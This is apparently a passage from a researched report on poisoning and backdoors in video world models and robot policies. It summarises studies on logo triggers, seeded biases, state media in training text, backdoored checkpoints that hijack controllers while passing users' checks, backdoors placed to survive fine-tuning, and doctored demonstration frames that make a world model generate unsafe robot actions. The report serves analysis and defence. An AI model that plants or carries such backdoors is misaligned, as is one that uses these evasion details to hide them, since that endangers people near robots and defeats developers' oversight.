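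A more believable version of the scenario keeps the logo but moves it to a warehouse. Suppose a robot maker fine-tunes a world model on outside footage, and somebody has added clips in which cartons with a certain logo never topple, however badly the robot stacks them. The false pattern is now visible on video, the trigger is a physical object, and the robot acts on the model's forecast immediately. BadDreamer demonstrated a similar attack in driving. The warehouse attack is also much easier, because the attacker has to get clips into a fine-tuning set of perhaps a few thousand instead of a pretraining set of 100 million.

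## Biases seeded without a trigger

The poisoned warehouse robot fails only when it sees a certain logo. If someone instead added clips in which no carton topples, whatever its label, the world model would learn to predict that every stack will hold, and the robot would stack badly whether or not the logo was present.

A seeded bias affects every relevant forecast, so it is easier to catch than a backdoor. If a model is biased towards predicting that stacks stay up, a tester who stacks a few cartons badly and compares the forecast with the result will find the bias, but only if the tester thinks to try this. Working out where the bias came from is harder. An attacker could create it just by choosing which genuine clips of stable stacks to upload, and footage collected innocently from well-run warehouses, where stacks rarely fall, would look the same.

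### Logos that nobody asked for

In *Silent Branding Attack*, a well-measured case of deliberate seeding, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned SDXL, an open image generator, on pictures of a toy in many settings, with captions that never mentioned the toy. When they asked for "a cozy campfire scene", the toy appeared in every picture, because the model had learned to include it unprompted.

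The researchers turned this effect into an attack that adds a company's logo to existing images. Their software fine-tunes a generator to draw the logo, then lightly edits each image repeatedly until the logo appears somewhere it fits, such as on a backpack. It redraws only that area, in the style of the original, and leaves the caption unchanged. People who reviewed 25 doctored images mixed with 25 originals rarely flagged the doctored ones.

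Jang and colleagues then fine-tuned SDXL on the doctored images and counted how often the logo appeared in the images it generated. They also tried a version with a trigger, in which only images of backpacks carried the logo.

| Share of training images with the logo | Logo rate, no trigger | Logo rate, "backpack" as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | not tested | 8.5% |
| 5% | not tested | 48.5% |
| 10% | not tested | 61.0% |
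| 25% | 10.5% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | not tested |
| 100% | 45.0% | not tested |

Without a trigger, the attacker had to doctor every image to reach a rate that the backpack version reached with only 5 percent of images doctored. So a bias that acts everywhere seems to require much more doctored data. A quarter of the clips used to pretrain the first Cosmos would be 25 million, and an outsider probably couldn't supply that many. A fine-tuning set of a few hundred clips is a far easier target. In the paper's scenario, the attacker likewise targets fine-tuning, by sharing an attractive dataset that other people download to fine-tune their own models.

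The attack should carry over to video to some extent, because Cosmos also learns by removing noise from captioned material. However, a machine writes the captions, and if it names the logo, the model can link the logo to that word and may draw it mainly when a prompt asks for it. If the captioner overlooks a small logo on a van, the attack works as it did on SDXL. Jang and colleagues tested only images, so this is an inference.

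Their work also shows that checking images one at a time can miss this kind of poisoning. GPT-4o struggled to spot individual doctored images, but it could find the repeated logo when the researchers showed it several images together and asked about the whole set. NVIDIA's pipeline compares clips with one another only to remove duplicates, and different street scenes that share a logo would not count as duplicates.

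### State media in language models

Bias can also enter training data without anyone intending to influence a model. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared CulturaX, a large open collection of web text, with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with those articles, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

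To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers further pretrained Llama 2, an open language model with 13 billion parameters, on scripted articles, then used standard training in English to make it an assistant. After 6,400 articles, its answers to Chinese questions about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Unscripted state news and ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but the effect was weaker. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, training a model to follow instructions removed most of a planted preference. In this study, the skew remained after that stage, perhaps because the later training was in English and the test questions were in Chinese.

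The evidence about commercial chatbots is less direct, since their training data is secret. Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English. Nine assistants, who did not know which answer was which, judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time, and found no difference on questions about other subjects. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly at home, chatbots also gave more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free. This correlation could have other causes. Messing, a co-author, repeated the comparison on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers, so the pattern is not limited to the 2023 and 2024 models the team first tested.

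The most useful finding for video is that the state text makes up 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents overall, but up to 24 percent of those that mention particular leaders and institutions. Someone who wants to skew how a world model depicts one narrow subject therefore needs to supply a large share of the footage of that subject, which may be a tiny share of the whole collection. If a forklift appeared online almost entirely in its manufacturer's promotional videos, where it never tips over, the manufacturer would have seeded a bias about it without thinking about world models.

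Other parts of the case transfer less well to video. Much of the state text spread as copies, and removing near-duplicates would reduce the amount of copied video. The text also had its strongest effect in the language it was written in. Video has no obvious equivalent, although footage from one country might mostly affect forecasts of scenes that look like that country.

### Skews measured in video models

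Researchers have measured several skews in video models that, as far as anyone knows, nobody planted, and the best documented concern people. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked four older open models for videos of "a person" baking, driving, reading and so on, and used other AI models to classify who appeared. More than nine in ten people in videos from one of the four, ModelScope, were White. When the prompts named an ethnicity but no gender, another model, VideoCrafter-2, showed men 88 percent of the time. A version that other developers had tuned to produce videos people prefer showed men 92 percent of the time, so the tuning had added to the inherited skew.

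A skew of this kind can look like an accurate picture of society. Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, generated 3,660 videos with OpenAI's Sora and measured how closely its depictions of 17 occupations resembled its depictions of men and women. The results had a correlation of 0.93 with the real share of men in each occupation. Correcting a bias without first measuring its direction can make it worse. When the researchers added an instruction to avoid bias to their prompts, the depictions of every occupation shifted towards under-represented groups. Sora already associated janitors and postal workers with Black people, so its depictions of those occupations became more skewed.

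The skew can also come from sources other than the video. *FAIRT2V* (2026) traces gender bias in video generators mainly to the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers. Developers often take such components from someone else, as NVIDIA did with Alibaba's video encoder. None of these studies tested whether a world model predicts the movements of under-represented people less accurately, which is what a carmaker would most want to know.

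The evidence for geographic bias is mixed. In *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?*, Liu and Zhang (2026) compared Sora 2 videos of 500 tourist attractions with photographs. Quality was fairly even across regions and depended only weakly on how famous the attraction was, although they had expected a bias towards rich Western countries. However, a model can render the Taj Mahal well and still be poor at predicting how people drive near it.

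Road data is much less even. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), the main driving datasets come from a handful of American and European cities and Singapore, and contain few near misses or other dangerous events. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) tests the effect of such gaps by training a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, on footage from countries that drive on the right and evaluating it in countries that drive on the left. The model still described scenes and judged distances reasonably well, but its planning of the car's movements suffered much more. The test did not involve a world model, but one that had only seen traffic keep right could plausibly go wrong in the same way.

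The skew most specific to world models is that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, because people tend to discard the failed ones. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) took actions that complete a task, altered them so that they should fail, for example by loosening the robot's grip or making it let go early, and checked whether each model's predicted video showed the failure. Two versions of Cosmos that had been adapted to a humanoid robot and received its raw motor commands showed the failure only 15 to 18 percent of the time, and otherwise showed the robot succeeding.

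Further training on successes can make this worse. The smaller version of DreamDojo, another robot world model, correctly showed the failure in 48.7 percent of cases before such training and 23.1 percent after it, while its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 14 to 92 percent. A robot maker who tested only ordinary tasks would have seen a large improvement and missed the decline. The larger version correctly showed the failure in 12.8 percent of cases both before and after, so the extra training can't be the only cause.

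### Generated video as training data

A skewed model can also pass on its skew through the video it generates. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh image generator on pictures from one they had already poisoned, and the second generator drew the logo too. The more often the first model drew the logo, the better it persisted in the second. An attacker doesn't need to tamper with the second dataset, because users of the first model supply the poisoned pictures by sharing them.

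Robot developers already train on generated video deliberately. In NVIDIA's apple-and-bowl experiment, a world model turned 100 recordings into 500 altered clips. If that model tended to draw bowls in the wrong place, all 500 could contain the error. Generated clips may also enter pretraining by accident, when a developer collects video from the web. NVIDIA's descriptions of its sources are too vague for outsiders to estimate how many of its clips came from other models. The experiment by Jang and colleagues is evidence that a skew can be passed on this way in images, but it doesn't show how much of the skew would remain in a video collection where most of the footage is real.

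### Why the same model is riskier for some users

How much a skew matters depends on how often a user meets the situations it affects. The measure of representational risk from Parmar captures this, because it is an average over the situations that a particular user meets. If those situations divide into rare and common ones, and a fraction *p* of them are rare, the formula becomes:

R = p · (error in rare situations) + (1 − p) · (error in common situations)

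Take a driving model with an error of 0.8 in rare situations, such as a pedestrian who steps out instead of back, and 0.02 in all others. For a carmaker whose cars meet the rare situations 0.1 percent of the time:

R = 0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.02 ≈ 0.021

For a carmaker in a busier city, where they make up 5 percent of cases:

R = 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.059

The second carmaker's risk is almost three times as high with the same weights. The first result is barely above the 0.02 that the model would score with no special weakness, so a developer who tests mostly on common situations could easily overlook the fault.

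The formula is better for reasoning about risk than for measuring it, because nobody knows the true probabilities of what might happen next on a real street. Parmar does not calculate the value for any actual model. The measure also does not account for harm, so an error about a pedestrian counts no more than an equally unlikely error about a plastic bag.

### The Foundry Problem

Parmar's claim that users cannot reliably repair such faults comes from *The Foundry Problem*, a legal essay published in March 2026 by Stanford Law School's CodeX centre. The essay concerns self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, as Cosmos does when it removes noise from video. It compares this stage of training to a foundry, where a flaw in the casting stays in the metal. Fine-tuning can adjust the model's behaviour "at the margins" but can't rebuild its picture of the world.

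One proposal divides faults into structural defects, which form during self-supervised training, and instructional defects, which come from fine-tuning, prompts or unsuitable uses. Structural defects include biases, backdoors and memorised private data. Under this proposal, the company that trained the base model should be liable for structural defects, and whoever fine-tuned or deployed it should be liable for instructional ones.

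The author applies American product liability law to world models. Under that law, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm. If a robot drops a glass because its world model has learned the wrong physics of glass, the alternative design would have been a model whose physics the developer had checked before licensing it. A backdoor planted by an outsider would count as a manufacturing defect, because the product differs from what its maker intended.

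The essay contains no experiments, and Parmar's point that no fine-tuning set covers every rare situation doesn't fully support his conclusion. It means no one can guarantee that a model is free of faults, but a user may still be able to repair a fault they know about. If the second carmaker collected footage of pedestrians stepping out and cut the error in those situations from 0.8 to 0.3, its risk would fall from 0.059 to 0.034.

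In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of repair on the bias towards success. They altered successful robot recordings, replayed them in a simulator to see which now failed, and fine-tuned a released model, Cosmos Policy, on the results. The original model predicted success for 79 percent of 484 failing action sequences. Fine-tuning with the verified failures and near-failures cut that figure to between 30 and 43 percent over four runs, while fine-tuning on the model's standard data left it at 80 percent.

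The repair was incomplete. In the best run, the model wrongly predicted failure for 38 percent of successful sequences, up from 31 percent. The improvement carried over to two other groups of tasks but not to a third, and the robot did not perform its tasks any better. Even so, the result contradicts the claim that nobody downstream can repair a structural defect. The claim seems plausible because routine fine-tuning did nothing and the successful method required the researchers to know what was wrong. Users looking for a backdoor have less information, because they don't know the trigger.

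There is a case for making developers liable even if users can repair some faults, because a developer can search the original data and fix a fault once for everyone, while each user would have to discover it separately. But a robot maker that knew about a fault it could repair and ignored it should arguably share the blame.

The line between structural and instructional defects is also less clear than the essay implies. DreamDojo's smaller version missed about half of the failures before its extra training, and that training made it miss more. If a robot based on it injured someone, a court would have to decide how much of the bias came from each company.

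The author's proposed "safe harbor" for careful developers also has a gap. A court would presume that a developer was not negligent if it had documented its data sources, tested for poisoning and followed a list of similar controls. An injured person could overturn the presumption by showing that the developer knew of a specific risk and neglected the relevant control. The safe harbor gives developers a reason to keep the records that Cosmos users currently lack. However, the author also wants strict liability for poisoned models, which means liability without proof of negligence, so the presumption would be no defence. A developer's protection could then depend on whether somebody had planted the bias on purpose, which the model and its training clips may not show.

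## Released models with hidden backdoors

An attacker who can change a model's finished weights, such as an insider or somebody who uploads an altered copy, doesn't need to get any video past a developer's filters. Unlike somebody who uploads doctored clips to the web, this attacker can also test the altered model and adjust it until the backdoor works.

Many world models only make predictions, and the robot maker adds its own controller, with its own data and goals. The attacker therefore has the difficult task of influencing the decisions of a controller that may not exist when the checkpoint is released. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that this is possible. The attacker in this study controls only the released checkpoint and loses access to it on release. The user chooses the task, supplies clean data, builds the controller and tests it, and never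 encounters the trigger while doing so.

### How a false prediction selects an action

Suppose an attacker wants a robot arm to swing left whenever a red sticker is in view. The robot maker plans to train the arm's policy on a world model's predictions, so the policy will learn whichever actions score well in those predictions.

The attacker picks a situation that the policy will often meet in training, such as the arm hovering over the table, and falsifies the world model's predictions there. If the arm swings left, the predicted future continues normally. If it does anything else, the model predicts a state that scores badly and that no later action can escape. The policy therefore learns to swing left from that position, even with clean data and the user's own scoring, because swinging left is the best choice inside the world model.

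The attacker also alters the encoder so that any image containing a red sticker produces the latent state for the hovering arm, whatever the rest of the scene looks like. When a sticker appears, the policy receives that latent state and swings the arm left. The checkpoint contains no rule linking stickers to swinging left, because that link forms only when the user trains the policy.

The policy would also swing left if the arm reached the hovering position with no sticker in view. According to Riaño and colleagues, this rarely appears in normal use because the policy can score better elsewhere and so learns to avoid that position.

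The attack on policies needs both changes. When the researchers left the encoder unchanged, the trigger had almost no effect. When they left out the dead end, the trigger still ruined the robot's performance, but the attacker no longer controlled how it moved.

The attack on planning works differently because there is no trained policy to mislead. Riaño and colleagues tested it on a small world model that Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, had released. The user supplies a picture of the goal, such as a block in its target position, and the encoder turns the picture into a latent state, z(goal). The planner then tries many sequences of actions, uses the world model to predict the latent state ẑ(H) at the end of each, and gives each sequence a cost:

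cost = ‖ẑ(H) − z(goal)‖²

The planner keeps the action sequences whose predicted results are closest to the goal, tries variations on them, and after several rounds carries out the best one. This comparison uses only predictions, not what would really happen. If the attacker falsifies the predictions that follow an image containing the trigger, sequences that begin with a swing to the left can appear to end closest to the goal. The planner then selects one of them, even though its own code works as intended.

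Riaño and colleagues had to design a separate attack for each kind of controller, so an attacker has to guess whether users will plan with the model or use it to train a policy. The planner's exact settings matter less, since the attack on planning still worked when the researchers changed how many sequences the planner tried and how many rounds it ran.

### Results with and without the trigger

The planning tests used four simulated tasks: reaching for a target with an arm, finding a way between two rooms, pushing a block into position and moving a cube. The policy tests used DreamerV3 and three simulated bodies that learn to walk or run. The table gives success rates for the planning tests and returns (total scores per episode) for the policy tests. The default trigger was a red patch in the camera image.

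| Task | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (planning) | 81% | 52% | 78% | 11% |
| TwoRoom (planning) | 87% | 87% | 87% | 29% |
| PushT (planning) | 96% | 94% | 82% | 1% |
| Cube (planning) | 68% | 60% | 67% | 25% |
| Walker walk (policy) | 940 | 940 | 961 | 42 |
| Cheetah run (policy) | 887 | 875 | 861 | 1 |
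| Quadruped walk (policy) | 591 | 585 | 519 | 209 |
| Walker run (policy) | 579 | 540 | 445 | 40 |

The attack worked best on Walker walk and Cheetah run. In both tasks, every joint followed the attacker's chosen movement at every step while the trigger was present, and the robot's return collapsed.

The researchers included clean models because a strange patch in the picture might confuse any controller. The patch usually made little difference to the clean models, but on Reacher it cut a clean model's success from 81 to 52 percent. Confusion may therefore also explain part of the poisoned model's drop to 11 percent. The direction of the arm's movement is better evidence of a backdoor. On a scale where 1 means an action points exactly in the attacker's chosen direction and 0 means no relation, the poisoned model averaged 0.95 on Reacher and the clean model about 0.

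The poisoned models also had to work normally without the trigger, and most did. The quadruped's performance dropped the most. The clean models in the table had gone through some extra fine-tuning, but compared with an untouched clean model, which reached a return of 697, poisoning reduced the quadruped's normal performance by about a quarter.

The hijack stopped as soon as the trigger disappeared. In one Reacher test, the trigger patch was visible only from step 100 to step 199. The match with the attacker's action was 0.02 before the patch appeared, 0.88 while it was visible and 0.06 afterwards. The arm then completed its task, so anyone who examined the robot after such an incident would find it working properly.

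The Walker run experiment tested whether the attack depends on knowing the user's goal. The attacker had prepared the model for a robot that learns to walk, but the user trained the robot to run. Four of its six joints still followed the movement the attacker chose, while the other two moved almost fully in the opposite direction. The attacker lost precise control, but the robot's return still fell from 445 to 40.

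Other triggers worked about as well on Reacher, including a change in the robot's colour, a blue tint over the whole picture and visible noise. Very faint noise also hijacked the arm, but success without the trigger fell to an average of 45 percent and varied widely between runs. The researchers changed the robot's colour inside the simulator and added the other triggers to the images digitally. They did not test a printed patch in front of a real camera.

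### What the user's own checks find

A careful robot maker would test a downloaded world model before building on it. Riaño and colleagues compared four poisoned checkpoints with seven clean ones they trained independently. They measured how well each model reproduced camera images, how accurately it predicted the next step, and how far its expectations were from what it then observed. Three of the four poisoned checkpoints fell within the normal variation among clean models on every measure, and the fourth clearly stood out.

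The one checkpoint that stood out should give users little reassurance, because an attacker can run the same checks before release, discard any checkpoint that fails and train another. Four checkpoints are also too few to estimate how often poisoning is detectable, and the proportion could be very different in a larger model.

Over longer predictions of seven steps, a poisoned model drifted slightly further from the truth than its clean counterpart, but a user would need the clean counterpart to notice the difference. Similarly, the quadruped's return of 519 looks poor only to someone who knows that a clean model reaches 697. Someone who downloads a model because they can't afford to train one will rarely have a clean version to compare it with.

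None of these checks includes the trigger, so they can't reveal what it does. The researchers also adapted a scanner that searches image encoders for signs of a backdoor. It separated poisoned from clean models only when they gave it the latent state the attacker had used, which a user wouldn't have. Without it, the scores overlapped. Detection at run time was also incomplete, and a robot that receives a warning mid-movement still needs a next action. A valid signature on the file would not help if the signer had released a poisoned checkpoint.

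### A trigger in the room

Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanWorld*, attacked world models under a different supply arrangement, in which the attacker provides a world model for an existing controller and the user runs both without retraining either. While poisoning the world model, the attacker can therefore see how that controller reacts and adjust the predictions until the controller picks the action the attacker wants. This could happen to a company that buys a complete robot system. The experiments by Riaño and colleagues are more relevant to a robot maker that trains its own controller, and the attacker's task in them is harder.

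The trigger in TrojanWorld is more realistic because the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the images. It is a magenta sphere placed in the simulated scene, and the robot's camera captures it like any other object. The sphere was visible for about 16 percent of each episode. On a drawer-opening task, a sphere placed two centimetres from its training position still cut the robot's success rate by at least two thirds.

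Huang and colleagues tested DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, which use trained policies, and TD-MPC2, which plans its actions. The eight tasks came from four benchmarks and included opening a drawer, turning a key and pushing buttons. The poisoned systems kept at least 98.8 percent of their normal performance when the sphere was absent. When it was present, success on the button tasks fell by 55 percent for DreamerV3 and 90 percent for R2-Dreamer. TD-MPC2 was harder to disrupt, with average losses of between 6 and 45 percent depending on the benchmark. Each test used only ten episodes, so the percentages could easily change in a larger trial.

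The biggest difference from the attack by Riaño and colleagues is that the attack by Huang and colleagues can continue after the trigger disappears. In two of the four DreamerV3 tasks that Huang and colleagues followed step by step, the robot continued the attacker's movement almost perfectly for the rest of the episode. In one example with R2-Dreamer, the robot had already completed its task, then undid its work. The researchers had trained for this persistence, and it largely faded when they left out that part of the training.

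How long the effect lasts also depends on the controller's memory. DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer carry an internal state forward, so a brief glimpse of the sphere can influence many later decisions. TD-MPC2 plans from a few recent images and recovers once the sphere no longer appears in them. When the sphere stayed in view for a whole episode, TD-MPC2's loss on one task rose from 18 percent to almost 100 percent.

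The attack by Shuai and colleagues, which makes a delivery rider disappear from a world model's forecast, is a useful comparison because the attacker never touches the weights directly. The rider vanished and a cleanly trained planner drove on in 86.2 percent of tests, compared with 12.5 percent when the world model was also clean. A rider in blue set off the same failure in 25 percent of tests and a yellow bicycle in 31 percent, so the trigger was less selective than someone tampering with weights might want. The researchers scored planned paths on recorded footage, so they did not show how a car would behave once its own movements changed the scene.

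The three studies are good evidence that a fault in a world model can affect a controller that nobody has tampered with. Attackers who control the weights have manipulated individual joints, but only in simple simulations. The attack through training data used real street footage, and its effect was less precise but still put a cyclist at risk.

### The distance from small models to Cosmos

LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters, and Maes and colleagues could train it on one graphics chip in a few hours, whereas training the first Cosmos used 10,000 chips for three months. Riaño and colleagues chose small models partly because few developers have released a world model with a complete control system that outsiders can reproduce. Small models also let them train clean versions for comparison, which would be extremely expensive with Cosmos.

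Nobody has shown that the attack works at that scale. A larger model might have more capacity for hidden behaviour, but it must also make sensible predictions about a much wider range of scenes, which could make a false region harder to hide. Meta's V-JEPA 2 would be a natural next model to test because it predicts latent states, as LeWorldModel does.

The attacker's access is an equally important limit, because Riaño and colleagues directly adjusted the model's latent states and the predictions that followed from them. Someone who uploads videos to the web can't choose which latent state a sticker produces, so this study offers little support for Parmar's warning about poisoned internet footage. It does support his broader claim that users inherit faults from the model they start with, because faults the researchers planted in small models still worked after a user built on those models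 with clean data.

The most plausible attackers are insiders and people who redistribute modified models. An insider at a major developer would reach more users but would have to get past colleagues and internal tests. Someone who uploads a compressed or fine-tuned copy of a popular model faces fewer obstacles, but users have to choose that copy over the original.

### Does fine-tuning remove a backdoor?

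In the main experiments by Riaño and colleagues, the user trained a new controller but did not change the world model's core weights. A robot maker would often fine-tune the world model as well.

In planning tests, fine-tuning poisoned models on clean data weakened the attacker's control. The share of triggered steps that closely followed the attacker's action fell from 95 to 39 percent. However, the trigger still usually made the robot fail. The robot succeeded in only 8 percent of triggered episodes, compared with 81 percent of normal ones.

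For the Walker policy, moderate fine-tuning didn't even weaken the attacker's control. The robot returned 946 normally and 24 with the trigger, and every triggered step still followed the attacker's movement. Riaño and colleagues also tried fine-tuning at different strengths on the full clean dataset and trained a new policy each time:

| Strength of fine-tuning | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Clean model after the same treatment, no trigger |
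|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 952 | 17 | 957 |
| Strong | 811 | 65 | 863 |
| Aggressive | 648 | 670 | 156 |

Aggressive fine-tuning removed the backdoor's effect but reduced the robot's normal performance by about a third. Even this result may be optimistic, because the same treatment nearly destroyed a clean model (last column). With less clean data, aggressive fine-tuning reduced the poisoned model's normal return to 52, too low for the model to be useful.

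A user who doesn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to accept this damage. Robot makers adjust fine-tuning for good performance on ordinary tasks. Of the three settings, the moderate one performs best on those tasks and is the one that leaves the backdoor fully working.

Other repairs had similar problems. One removes suspicious-looking parts of the network. Applied moderately, it stopped the Walker from following the attacker's movement and left the return without the trigger at 920, but the return with the trigger was still only 22. A user who checked only whether the robot still followed the attacker's movement would wrongly conclude that it was safe. Huang and colleagues tried three defences against TrojanWorld on one task. The most successful cut the loss caused by the trigger from 50 to 28 percent, but the robot still followed the attacker's movement while the sphere was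 visible.

Riaño and colleagues think these repairs fail because clean data never exposes the model to the situations the trigger creates. A user who knew the trigger could presumably include it in the fine-tuning data with correct outcomes, much as Xu and colleagues reduced the bias towards success by training on failures. Riaño and colleagues didn't test this, because they assumed the user wouldn't know the trigger.

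The most direct evidence that an attacker can plan for fine-tuning comes from vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn images and an instruction into movements. Though not world models, they do the same job as the policy NVIDIA made from Cosmos3-Nano, and robot makers adapt them in much the same way. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on these models called INFUSE. The attacker poisons a base model before release, and the user then fine-tunes it on clean data that the attacker never sees.

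Zhou and colleagues first measured which parts of a model change during ordinary fine-tuning. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements. The INFUSE attack puts the backdoor only in the parts that barely change. If the trigger is a blue mug, for example, the robot fails at its task whenever the mug is in view.

The table gives average results after the user's fine-tuning. The researchers' "attack score" measures how much the trigger lowers the model's success, with a penalty if the poisoned model also does worse without the trigger. BadVLA is an earlier attack included for comparison.

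| Model and test | Clean model, success | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, trigger | INFUSE attack score | BadVLA attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated (LIBERO) | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, simulated (LIBERO) | 96.8% | 90.7% | 8.2% | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, simulated (SimplerEnv) | 42.7% | 40.8% | 0.7% | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA, real robot arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

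The 79.8 percent score overstates the real-robot result. The arm succeeded only 28 percent of the time without the trigger, so the backdoor made an already unreliable robot worse. The simulated OpenVLA result is much clearer, with success falling from 95 to 3 percent. BadVLA is also a weak baseline here, because it assumes that the attacker can influence the user's fine-tuning.

Ordinary fine-tuning can nearly erase a backdoor or hardly affect it, depending on where in the model the backdoor was placed. Zhou and colleagues tested this on OpenVLA by keeping the method the same and changing only the backdoor's location. After fine-tuning, the attack score was 42.2 percent when the backdoor was spread across the whole model, 10.8 percent when it was in the parts that fine-tuning changes most, and 95.3 percent when it was in the parts that change least.

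The researchers say INFUSE survives arbitrary fine-tuning, but their evidence is narrower. In the LIBERO tests, the attacker's training tasks and the user's tasks came from the same simulated family. Heavily retraining the whole model on very different data might do more damage to the backdoor, and probably to the model as well.

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model to carry out a different task when it sees the trigger, rather than simply fail. For example, it might pick up a cup instead of a bowl. In one set of simulated tasks, the model completed the attacker's task in 86.4 percent of triggered trials and succeeded in 95.2 percent of trials without the trigger.

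The attacker in that case controlled how the model was trained as well as poisoning 1 percent of the training data, which takes more access than an outsider would get by contributing a few bad recordings. With the same share of poisoned data, the better of two earlier methods that used ordinary mixed training reached only 14.8 percent. For a robot maker, the main result therefore shows the risk of using a model trained by an untrustworthy party, while the 14.8 percent is a better guide to the risk from a contaminated dataset.

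Research on whether later training removes a backdoor from a language model is mixed. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites both research on fine-tuning on clean data as a lightweight defence and studies in which backdoors survived later training, including safety training.

The comparison in *The Foundry Problem* to a flaw in the casting therefore fits some backdoors much better than others, and it fits best when fine-tuning leaves the affected weights unchanged. If a downstream user keeps the Alibaba video encoder in Cosmos 3 frozen, as NVIDIA does, fine-tuning the rest of the model won't change the encoder's weights. Experiments by Riaño and colleagues suggest that an altered encoder couldn't dictate a precise movement on its own. It might still make one object look like another or omit an object from the latent state, but nobody has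 tested that attack on Cosmos.

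## Robot demonstrations that do harm only after a world model processes them

A robot can learn dangerous behaviour even when the world model's weights are clean and every recording the robot maker bought shows safe behaviour. Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, consider a robot maker that buys recorded demonstrations in which the seller has altered the pixels of some frames. A robot trained directly on these recordings would learn the safe movements in them. But the robot maker first feeds them to a world model to get more training data, and the altered pixels make the world model generate unsafe demonstrations or false consequences.

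A doctored frame affects only the predictions that start from it, not the world model itself. The lasting damage is to the policy trained on those predictions.

This gives the seller an advantage over an attacker who poisons a generator and hopes the poison appears in its output. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) reports that poisoned language models rarely reproduce the poison in synthetic text, even when 40 percent of their training data was poisoned, because the attacker doesn't choose the prompts. The seller supplies part of every prompt, since the world model starts from the seller's frames.

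### Overriding the instruction

A text-conditioned world model takes an opening frame and a written instruction, and generates a video of the robot carrying out the instruction. An inverse dynamics model then estimates the arm's movements from the video. The robot maker can train a vision-language-action model on the video, instruction and movements, including for tasks that nobody recorded.

Suppose the opening frame shows a toy train, a bomb and a gift box, and the instruction is to put the train in the box. The seller alters the frame so that the world model responds as if the instruction were to put the bomb in the box. The written instruction stays the same, and a person still sees the same three objects in the frame.

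Rathbun and colleagues tested this on a two-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Predict2.5 that they had fine-tuned on the simulated LIBERO tasks. They built three new scenes and tried three dangerous objects in each. For every object they made five doctored frames, generated four videos from each, and watched them to see whether the arm did what the attacker wanted. The table averages the results over the three objects in each scene. A specific instruction might mention a "blue and red toy train", while a vague one mentions only a "toy train".

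| Attacker's goal | Familiar camera, specific instruction | Familiar camera, vague instruction | Unfamiliar camera, specific instruction | Unfamiliar camera, vague instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon or explosive in the gift box | 5% | 27% | 43% | 57% |
| Oil or cardboard item on the stove | 0% | 2% | 23% | 35% |
| Metal object on a plate for the microwave | 8% | 17% | 12% | 33% |
| Average of all nine objects | 4% | 15% | 26% | 42% |

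With clean frames, the arm never moved a dangerous object except the gun, which it put in the box in 5 to 10 percent of videos.

The researchers had expected the model to be easier to manipulate when it was uncertain, and the results support this. Moving the camera to an unfamiliar position very close to the one used in the training recordings made the attack much more successful. This is a problem for the buyer because the seller decides where the camera goes. However, the buyer writes the instruction, and a more specific instruction reduced the attack's success at both camera positions.

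The averages hide large differences between objects. With the unfamiliar camera and a vague instruction, the attack worked in every video for the gun, 90 percent for a cereal box and only 5 percent for the oil. In the stove recordings used for fine-tuning, the arm always moved a skillet or a moka pot, so the model was hard to steer towards anything else. Each result comes from only five doctored frames.

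A dangerous object has to be in the scene already. A buyer would notice a bomb next to a gift box, but not a cheese grater next to a plate. The grater attack worked in 25 to 55 percent of videos, depending on the camera and the instruction.

In nearly all the successful grater videos, the grater turned into a safe item, such as a steak, and the arm then reached for it. A robot that learned these movements would put metal in the microwave, because they lead to where the real grater is. A reviewer who watched only the end of such a video would see the robot pick up the steak as instructed, which is one reason the researchers judged the videos themselves instead of leaving it to an AI model.

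The attack is a proof of concept for vision-language-action models, because the researchers did not get as far as training an unsafe robot this way. Cosmos-Predict2.5 sometimes generated videos in which objects appeared from nowhere or an arm gripped them in impossible ways, and the inverse dynamics model estimated movements poorly in the new scenes. Many of the failed attacks would still have been a nuisance, because the resulting videos showed neither the attacker's task nor the buyer's.

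### Making every other action fail

Action-conditioned world models take proposed movements as input instead of written instructions, so developers can use them for reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error in futures the model generates. These futures start from the seller's frames.

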